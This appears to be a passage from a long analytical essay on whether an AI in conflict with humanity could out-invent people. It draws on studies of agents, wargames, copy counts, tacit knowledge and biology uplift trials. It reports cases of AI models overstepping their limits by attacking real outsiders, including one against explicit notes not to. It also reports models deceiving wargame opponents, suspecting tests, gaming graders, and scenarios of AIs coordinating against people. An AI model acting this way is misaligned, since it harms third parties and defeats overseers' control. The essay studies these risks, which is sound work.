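Both investigations concluded that the model was determined to finish its task and reasoned badly about whether it should. In July, Anthropic treated its own incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. By September, Anthropic described Claude's reasoning as biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and called its behavior reckless. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide anything. Järviniemi and colleagues use the term "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. In separate runs, when they gave it the same information but let it resume the task without asking, it attacked. In 3 of 25 cases, it went ahead even though the notes it was working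 from included an instruction not to attack.

The route to PyPI was partly strategic invention. The model kept pursuing its goal through a series of obstacles and found a way past each one without being shown how. But its methods were familiar. Malicious packages are a common problem on PyPI, and human attackers used invented identities to wear down the maintainer of the XZ Utils software in a plot that came to light in 2024. More tellingly, Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some of the UK cases, the agent chose the harmful route straight away even when it had instructions for solving the exercise as intended. A good strategist leaves the game for better moves outside it, but these models sometimes left when they had a perfectly good move inside it. By attacking strangers in the open, they also prompted both organizations to tighten their security.

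Such acts can still do harm in a conflict when they result from recklessness rather than strategy. Anthropic admits that its testing before release had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within bounds. The attacks were therefore moves the testers had not listed, regardless of why the model made them. The maintainer of a software project also has to deal with a fake account in the same way whether it was created as part of a strategy or by a model persisting at a task.

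The bias would probably hurt an AI at war as well. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the history of the task were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence, but its commitment to a plan made it less likely to do so correctly. The French command's confidence about the Ardennes was a similar mistake. An opponent who knew which conclusions an AI was biased toward could give it reasons to reach them.

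Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated exercises to find out how common the behavior was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when a model held back, recorded why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
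| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The later Claude models attacked much less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their behavior was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The right-hand column is more useful for judging who would win a conflict. When Mythos 5 held back, it was usually because of an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA. For a model like that, the ability to carry out a move is a more dependable limit than its judgment about whether to make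 it.

### Invention where something can check the answer

Better evidence of invention comes from mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, runs the results and keeps the programs that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, which anyone can check by working through the algebra. A method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 7 multiplications for 2×2 grids, and therefore 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 grids. Specialists had been trying to improve on this kind of method ever since.

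In January 2026, a system combining OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, settled a question the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked about factorials. He asked how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof, which takes one prime number at a time and reduces the question to how often digits carry when two numbers are added. The system wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. The program can't check whether a theorem is the one somebody meant. Erdős's wording allowed trivial answers, so people had to decide what he was asking, which is roughly the job Kasparov thinks machines can't do.

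This was a minor problem that few mathematicians had worked on, and AI systems have since settled much better-known ones. They have also become good at research-level calculation. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right for less than $3 per problem. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so Astra discovered nothing new, but it could not have looked the answers up.

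These results show that a machine trained on human writing can do more than repeat it. In each case, a program, a proof checker or an answer sheet separated good ideas from bad ones quickly and without mistakes, which nothing can do in a war. In the earlier model of choosing plans, the value of the chosen plan was the planner's judgment, *r*, multiplied by the value of the best plan considered. A reliable checker sets *r* to 1, so a system can produce a thousand ideas, most of them worthless, and lose only computing time.

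### Invention where people have to judge

AI systems have a much weaker record when nothing checks their answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models choose between AI safety research proposals. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were well apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Nearly all the models, including some that lead on practical computing tasks, scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

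To apply that gap to a contest of plans, suppose that the true values of plans and a planner's impressions of them both follow bell curves. The planner then picks the better of two random plans with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to an *r* of 0.31, and 77% to an *r* of 0.75. If the AI again considers 1,000 plans and the humans only 10, the AI's choice is worth 0.31 × 3.24, or about 1.0. The humans' choice is worth 0.75 × 1.54, or about 1.15, so they come out slightly ahead.

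But the lead is very small. The AI would draw level with an accuracy of about 62%, and each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way. On pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, which would put the AI well ahead, at 1.8. So judgment barely better than chance may be enough for a planner with a huge number of ideas. This assumes that the AI's thousand plans really differ, but language models tend to produce similar ones. It also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgment than theirs would have lost points on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them.

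*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by six AI models with what people published in the same four fields in 2026. The models, which had read the literature up to 2025, chose the right topics and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people went on to pursue. Experts who judged proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas matched no human paper, especially on their chances of success. This suggests that the models hadn't simply found better approaches.

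Someone who believes in unrecognizable moves would not accept the experts' verdict, since people in the 11th century would have marked down the air conditioner too. Carrying out the ideas is a better test than opinion alone. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a pair of studies on language models from 2024 and 2025 in which reviewers first rated the models' research ideas as more novel than researchers' own, though less feasible. After experts carried out ideas of both kinds, the models' advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The studies found no model ideas whose value reviewers had initially missed, though the models are old by now.

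Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents do all of the research themselves. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

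The agents did all the engineering without help, and their opening ideas were close to the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and then treated the failures as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. Over dozens of rounds, automated reviewers judged the papers not good enough, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kirgis and colleagues tried on one of the questions as a check, failed in nearly all the same ways.

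The agent gave up on its best plan after a minor setback, stuck with a worse one despite repeated warnings, and finished with most of its resources unused. We would expect the opposite from an agent that changes the game when it is losing, and the behavior is odd in a relative of Mythos 5, which kept trying when it was blocked. One possible explanation is that failure is obvious in hacking. If the account doesn't open or the password doesn't work, the agent tries something else. But in research, even a weak experiment produces a result that the agent can write up.

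The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) nevertheless see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. The gap seems well supported, but it is less clear that it is growing, because there are few open-ended tests and most have been run only once, on different models. Still, newer models haven't obviously closed it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes that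 GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at pursuing whatever an automated grader will reward.

### Why a war is hard to learn from

War belongs mostly on the open-ended side of this gap. It allows few trials, the results come late, and the enemy tries to hide them. In 1944, British intelligence used double agents to send the Germans misleading reports of where their V-1 flying bombs were landing, so that the Germans would keep aiming short of central London. The Germans fired thousands of these bombs at a fixed target, which is about as close to a repeatable experiment as war offers, yet the British could still corrupt the measurements.

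Suppose an AI has two plans, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time, and doesn't know which is which. If it tries each plan once and keeps the one that did better, tossing a coin when they tie, it will choose correctly 60% of the time. With ten trials of each, this rises to about 81%, and with a hundred the right choice is nearly certain. If the enemy disguises a quarter of the results, so that successes look like failures and failures like successes, ten trials of each plan lead to the right choice only about 67% of the time. A chess program can run a hundred trials in a moment, but an army that has to fight a battle for each trial is unlikely to get even ten.

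This applies equally to human commanders, who have never had a proof checker either. It is a greater handicap for an AI only if more of the AI's ability comes from checked answers, which is true of present systems, judging by TASTE and the rejected papers. Some wartime work can be checked, however. An intruder usually knows at once whether a password works, a codebreaker can see whether the decrypted message makes sense, and engineers can test a good deal of a weapon's design in simulation or on a range. An AI might therefore be far better than people at these tasks but no better at deciding how to use the results. How bad that would be for people depends on whether the conflict lasts long enough for strategy to matter.

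### Language models in wargames

Military exercises come closer to real conflict, though no AI in them has faced an enemy with anything at stake. Language models can play without a list of moves, as they did in Hogan and Brennen's crisis game. War was far more common in that game when the leaders' instructions put national aims ahead of peace. The aim a model receives can therefore matter as much as its situation.

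Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers against one another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he reports that at least one side used nuclear weapons in nearly all of the 21 games. The models could announce one action and take another, and they used this to mislead their opponents. GPT-5.2 played differently when only the time limit changed. It was restrained and kept losing when the game had no fixed end, but with a deadline it escalated sharply as time ran out and won most of its games.

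The deception is evidence that language models reason about what the other side believes, which a player needs to do to exploit a hypergame. But Payne's players chose their actions from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, so none could make a move the designer had not listed. The change in GPT-5.2's conduct can also support either side. A model that adapts to the deadline is responding to the game it is in. But if its conduct depends that much on how somebody describes the game, an opponent who could influence the description would have a good way to control it.

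The US Air Force has compared AI plans with human ones in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Operators and software receive the same battle management problem, such as which aircraft and weapons to use against a set of targets, and each produces options for solving it. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described a trial in which the software produced ten options in about ten seconds, while the human team produced three in about 16 minutes. He added that not all of the software's options were workable. Some overlooked the effect of the weather on a weapon's sensor.

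That fault seems to have been fixable. After a third round of experiments, the Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations up to 90% faster than people did, and that 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. If these figures are representative, the software went from producing many options of mixed quality to producing many good ones within months.

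The comparison slightly favors the software because it sets the best of several systems against people in general. The type of problem is a more important limit. The aircraft, weapons and targets were all on a list, and whether a missile can reach a target in bad weather has a definite answer that an expert can look up. DASH therefore tested planning under a nearly closed set of rules, where one would expect software to do well. "Viable" means only that a force could carry out the plan. No enemy responded to the plans, so the experiments can't show whether the viable ones would have won.

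## Many people against many copies

In the Air Force's trials, the software competed with small teams. An AI at war with humanity would face about eight billion people, who have lived different lives and can all look for unlisted moves at once. One of them might think of something the AI has missed. This argument doesn't assume that machines are bad at abduction or judgment, so it still applies when a better model comes out. But an AI can also run as many copies of itself as it has computers for.

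### What billions of people know

More people can make more attempts at finding a move, and they also know more between them. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. He was explaining why central planning works badly, but much of the knowledge that matters in a war is scattered in the same way. A farmer knows which road floods in April, and a technician knows that the alarm at a substation has been broken for a year. Each fact makes a move possible, and someone who lacks the fact can't find the move by thinking harder.

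The farmer's knowledge is useful only if the farmer can act on it or get it to someone who can. In Hayek's account of the economy, prices pass on much of what people need to know. A shortage of tin raises its price, and people use less tin without needing to know why the price rose. Nothing comparable spreads ideas in a war. The farmer has to find an officer, who has to believe the story and be free to act on it.

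An AI also doesn't have to work from the center, as a planner does. Copies of it might already be doing the farm's accounts and monitoring the substation, and people describe their circumstances to AI systems whenever they ask for help. The research group AI Impacts notes in an essay that people also pick up information by copying habits and by using objects that embody their makers' knowledge, and that a system trained on the internet may lack some of this information. The group's best guess is still that AI systems would draw on humanity's stock of information better than people do. If so, local knowledge helps people most where the AI has no presence, or where people have stopped sharing information with it.

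### How many copies an AI could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined that somebody builds an AI around 2036 that can do anything a person working remotely can do. He assumed that training it takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could instead run copies for a combined 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the AI could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money for more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, which might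 bring the number into the billions.

Karnofsky's inputs are very uncertain. They come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but he set the running cost at a tenth of her central estimate and the training budget at about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Raising only the running cost to her central estimate reduces the number of copies to 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using all of her central estimates would give more copies than his figures do, but at a later date.

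Epoch AI has since made estimates from actual hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make, since the memory supply limits chip production. They then multiplied by the number of agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, that each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents for the most capable models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient and cheaper model, would allow about 1.9 billion. Because agents run nights and weekends, those using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and those using DeepSeek would work as many as up to 8 billion.

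According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Karnofsky's number of copies therefore looks reasonable, and the hardware may exist well before 2036. But Li and Bye count working hours and warn that the quality of the work varies. Their totals also cover all the world's new AI chips. Many companies would share those chips and run different models on them, mostly for paying customers, so an AI that turned against people would probably begin with a small share of the chips.

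It would also be hard to put 300 million workers to use. A company that hired even a million people overnight would have to divide up the work, check it and fit the pieces together. In a July 2026 report summarized by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that this difficulty could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability.

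Still, without many copies of itself, an AI would be in a much weaker position. As AI Impacts points out, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest scientist of his time. A single AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann could not do the work of the whole project.

### The best of many ideas

Suppose each searcher produces one idea, and the values of the ideas are independent draws from the same distribution. The table shows how good the best idea is likely to be. In the middle column, values follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations above the average idea. In the right column, they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which a few ideas are worth far more than the rest.

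| Independent ideas | Expected best, bell curve | Expected best, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 28 times the average |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 890 times the average |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 28,000 times the average |

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, about one idea in a million is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average, and about one in a billion is more than 6. Going from a million ideas to a billion therefore improves the best one by only about 1.2 standard deviations. A million searchers would do as well as a billion if their average idea were 1.2 standard deviations better.

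On these assumptions, eight billion people could expect a best idea of about 6.4, and 300 million copies one of about 5.9. The copies would match the humans if their average idea were half a standard deviation better. Eight billion is probably too high, since most people in a war are busy surviving or doing other jobs. Getting a million people to look seriously for moves, with someone listening to them, would be a remarkable effort, and they could expect a best idea of 4.9. The copies would also produce ideas faster, as the software did in the Air Force's trials.

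With the Pareto distribution, having a thousand times as many people or copies makes a side's best idea about 32 times as valuable. Numbers therefore matter more if a few extraordinary moves decide wars, whichever side has the numbers.

In some fields the ablest individual matters more than the number of people trying. AI Impacts imagines grading mathematical problems by difficulty. If several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem, humanity as a whole can't either. The first AI that could would be only slightly better than the best mathematician but would have surpassed all mathematicians combined. If finding the decisive move is like this, adding people would not help much.

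The planner also has to recognize the best idea. If the planner's judgment, *r*, is 0.5 instead of a perfect 1, choosing from a billion ideas yields a plan worth about 3.0, which is less than a planner with perfect judgment would get from a thousand ideas.

### How alike the ideas are

The table's figures are for independent ideas, but copies of one model have the same training and will often think of the same thing. We can represent this by splitting each idea's value into a part shared by all the copies' ideas and a part unique to that idea. If the correlation between the values of any two ideas is ρ, the expected value of the best idea is √(1 − ρ) times the figure for independent ideas. With a correlation of 0.75, the multiplier is one half. The expected best idea from a billion copies is then about 3.0, slightly worse than that from a thousand independent minds.

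The shared part, which has a standard deviation of 0.87, also makes the result less reliable. About one time in six, it lowers the value of all the copies' ideas so much that the best of the billion is worth less than 2.2.

People aren't independent either, since they go to similar schools and follow the same news. If a million people's ideas had a correlation of 0.2, we could expect their best idea to be about 4.35 standard deviations above average. The billion copies' ideas would need to be 1.3 standard deviations better on average to match that.

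These correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for war plans. But language models repeat themselves in other fields. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Models from different companies gave similar answers, so combining them may add less variety than one would hope. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model generate 4,000 research ideas per topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. In the bell-curve model, going from 4,000 independent ideas to 200 lowers the expected best from 3.6 to 2.7.

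These studies measured how similar the ideas were, not how good they were. An AI could also take steps to vary its ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) found that GPT-4's ideas for new products were less varied than those of groups of people, but asking it to reason in stages brought the variety close to the human level. Giving copies different information should help too, since copies of Claude Mythos 5 that lacked the history of the task were better at recognizing a real system.

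A high average can also make up for a lack of variety. *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2023) compared 200 product ideas from university students with 200 from GPT-4. Of the 40 ideas that consumers said they were most likely to buy, 35 came from GPT-4, even though its ideas were slightly less novel. But the consumers had only read descriptions, and the AI research ideas in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study lost their advantage once experts carried them out. A military plan also has to be carried out, so the research ideas are probably the better guide. These models are now old, however, and newer ones may have better ideas.

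Sameness can also make an AI easier to predict. If people have a similar model, they can ask it what it would do in the enemy's place and prepare for its answers. This would catch the ideas that such models often have, though an attacker may need only one that they rarely have.

The model doesn't account for searchers building on one another's attempts, so a side that quickly shares its results gains more from its numbers than the table suggests. It also leaves out that a war takes a long series of good moves and that somebody has to carry out each of them. Finally, it draws everyone's ideas from the same distribution, but the farmer who knows about the flooded road may have an idea that no copy would reach, however many times it tried.

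### Agreement and division

Variety helps a group when only one member needs to succeed. Suppose an attacker tries a trick on ten guards, each with a 20% chance of falling for it. All ten will fall for it about once in ten million attempts if they judge independently, but 20% of the time if they are copies that always react alike. The ring attack on KataGo is dangerous because it threatens every copy of the version it was built to beat.

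The comparison reverses when a single failure is enough to lose. At least one of the ten independent guards falls for the trick 89% of the time, compared with 20% for the copies. A group of people can find a countermove if any one of them thinks of it, but they can keep a surprise secret only if none of them reveals it. If each of a thousand people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the secret away, it gets out 63% of the time.

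People also disagree about what they want, including whether to fight at all. An AI could offer one government better terms than another, or recruit individuals. The Spanish conquest of Mexico depended on large numbers of local allies, and part of a divided human majority may likewise side with the AI.

Copies would presumably agree more easily than people do. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems would coordinate better, and Cold Takes suggests that they could open email accounts and write to one another. There is little evidence yet. Anthropic found no cooperation between copies in its hacking incidents. In Hogan and Brennen's crisis game, one model played both leaders, yet they often went to war. So copies don't automatically take the same side. They need a common aim, and current models get much of their aim from their instructions.

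### People with AIs of their own

People could have AI's help in a conflict. Most of the agents Li and Bye count would be working for people when it began, and if those agents stayed loyal, the human side would have more copies as well as more people. Suppose 99 million agents helped humanity and one million fought it. By the bell-curve arithmetic, the larger group's best idea would be only about 0.8 standard deviations better than the smaller group's, but the larger group could do 99 times as much work, which would be very useful for tasks like finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

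Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two competing firms, one run entirely by AIs and the other with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. They expect the human-led firm to remain competitive, since its AIs would do the work that machines do best. In their view, AIs with long-term goals could take over only if they were far more useful than AIs limited to short tasks, because otherwise people could use the limited kind without falling behind. Barak and Edelman add that people may be able to extract the useful parts of an AI with long-term goals and use them without the goals.

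In Understanding AI, Lee points out that someone who keeps losing to a chess engine can run another copy of it, play the moves it recommends and win about half the time. He doubts that the best AI will be dramatically smarter than humans who get similar help from the second-best, because he expects rival companies to catch up with a new leader within months. He also expects people to be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals.

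Whether this works depends first on how good the second-best AI is. Lee's chess player would score only 24% with an engine rated 200 points below the opponent's. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in hacking and related skills by six to seven months. Such a delay can matter a lot, since leading models took about four months to go from almost total failure on ARC-AGI-3 to respectable scores. But people would start with far more resources than a rogue AI, so their AI advisers might not need to be as capable as it is.

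Keeping a person in charge also has disadvantages. AI Impacts observes that an AI pursuing its own goal can fit every step to that goal, whereas a tool working on one part of a problem lacks information about the rest. An AI also uses its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool. AI Impacts expects this to matter most in brief, fast tasks and much less in large decisions, where consulting a tool takes little of the total time. People with AI advisers would therefore do worst in a cyberattack that lasts hours and better in a war that lasts years. They could let their AIs act alone in a cyberattack, but then a disloyal AI could do great damage.

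Karnofsky doubts that people could count on this loyalty. He argues in Cold Takes that AIs might side with one another, in reply to the objection that none could dominate if many companies and governments had AI. If the AIs did side together, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". Dividing AI among many owners would then not protect people, because the agents they had hoped to use would be on the other side.

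AIs coordinating against humanity is a serious possibility, but Karnofsky's essay asks readers to suppose it from the start and leaves the reasons for later. AIs with different goals would have reasons to distrust one another, and some might get a better deal from people than from other AIs. In Payne's wargames, models from different companies deceived and threatened each other, though he had cast them as rivals.

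The similarity of AI models makes Karnofsky's answer more plausible. Suppose people rely on ten models, each with a 10% chance of turning against them. If the chances are independent, all ten turn in only one in ten billion cases. If all ten share one flaw because their makers trained them in similar ways, they all turn 10% of the time. So the similarity that limits an enemy AI's ideas could also make people's own AIs less dependable.

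People can protect themselves somewhat by checking what their AIs produce. Barak and Edelman point out that verifying an answer is usually easier than finding it. They suggest using AI to write much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would block many attacks whatever the AI's motives. AI systems also do best at this kind of checkable work. Advice about whom to attack or what to concede is harder to verify, so people would have to judge it for themselves or trust the adviser. Barak and Edelman admit that even an AI trained only on short tasks might acquire long-term goals by accident, though they think preventing this would be easier than giving the right goals to an AI designed to have long-term ones.

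People would also need their AIs running before the fighting started, on computers the enemy didn't control. Waiting a few months for a rival model, as Lee describes, would take too long if the first attack were decisive. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the danger to a revolution, in which people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

If AIs attacked, people might shut down the data centers. But loyal and disloyal AIs could be running in the same buildings, and people who couldn't tell them apart would have to switch off both. Karnofsky thinks AIs with a hidden base could then build up more resources than people, who would be getting little use out of their machines. People would therefore have to find out before the conflict which AIs they could trust, while a disloyal one still had every reason to behave well.

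## Practical know-how and physical reach

In the route example, an attacker whose vehicles couldn't cross the central route gained nothing by finding it. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would have the same problem with any plan that required someone to turn a valve or load a truck. They might lack an experienced plumber's knowledge of how to do the work. Even if they had it, they might lack *physical access*, the ability to act on objects, machines and places, directly or through others. Kasparov's latest reason for calm, that an AI can't make the equipment for a biological weapon by itself, depends on both limits.

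### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they keep it upright, and a child who memorized a correct explanation would still fall off. Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*. It differs from the local facts in Hayek's argument, which can be put into words. A farmer can tell an officer which road floods in April, but can't teach the officer to get a tractor out of the mud just by explaining how.

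In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical skill people develop by dealing with particular, changing conditions. A captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship to a local pilot near the harbor, because the pilot knows that harbor's currents and shoals. Scott thought many grand government schemes failed because the planners ignored this kind of skill. One of his examples is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do exactly what the regulations require. Paris taxi drivers have brought traffic to a halt by obeying the whole traffic code. If the rules for driving a taxi leave out so much, an AI that had read every manual in a power station might still be a poor operator.

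MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. In their view, if the existing designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone building a bomb later would have to partly reinvent it.

They gave some of their evidence in a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* During the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet project had excellent physicists and Stalin's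 full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also set out to copy the American bomb and took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though it had scientists who had worked on the original.

A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and we can't tell how much of the four years went into relearning skills. Both countries eventually succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. This history suggests that missing know-how causes delays and failed attempts but doesn't stop a determined group for good. A four-year delay could decide a war, but it might not matter to an AI that was prepared to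 wait.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If nobody has written a skill down, somebody still could, or an AI might piece it together from thousands of accounts of work that went wrong. But an AI has to practice a skill that can't be written down.

Machines can practice too, though. AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing, and its judgment is tacit in Polanyi's sense because no one can turn it into rules that a person could follow. Machine learning is largely a way of acquiring skills that people can't describe. A language model can practice programming or hacking as often as its makers like, since the work takes place on a computer. But it has far fewer opportunities to practice physical work, and someone has to provide them.

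### The written test and the laboratory

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which require looking at images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives similar results for a different set of troubleshooting questions, on which the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts. Because these questions are practical, the results may mean that laboratory know-how is less tacit than people supposed.

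In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether such knowledge would help beginners in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in four-hour sessions for eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. All participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models. They then received goals that modeled stages in producing a virus, without instructions for reaching them. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

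Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

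The models probably helped a little. People who had them succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across everyone who took part. They also got further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact gave an estimated 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Polanyi might have expected this, because a video can show how to hold a tool without anybody having to put it into words.

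Most forecasters had expected the models to make a much larger difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were in, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median prediction of 40% for the language-model group. That may be chance, since there were only 17 of them, but people who have had a tacit skill for years may well forget how long it took to learn.

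*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written questions instead of laboratory work. It reports that those with language models scored more than five times as high on the Virology Capabilities Test as those with only the internet.

| What novices did | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Grew cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
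| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast for the core tasks | 12% | 27% |

A model can be very good at the written test and of little use in the laboratory for several reasons. An expert wrote each test question and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details are relevant, and may not recognize a bad answer. Success in the laboratory also required many steps to go right. If a project has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 75% of the time, the project succeeds about 6% of the time. Good advice that raised the figure to 85% for five of the steps would increase the project's success rate to only about 11%, and a trial of 153 people could easily miss that difference. Tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy, might explain the rest of the gap.

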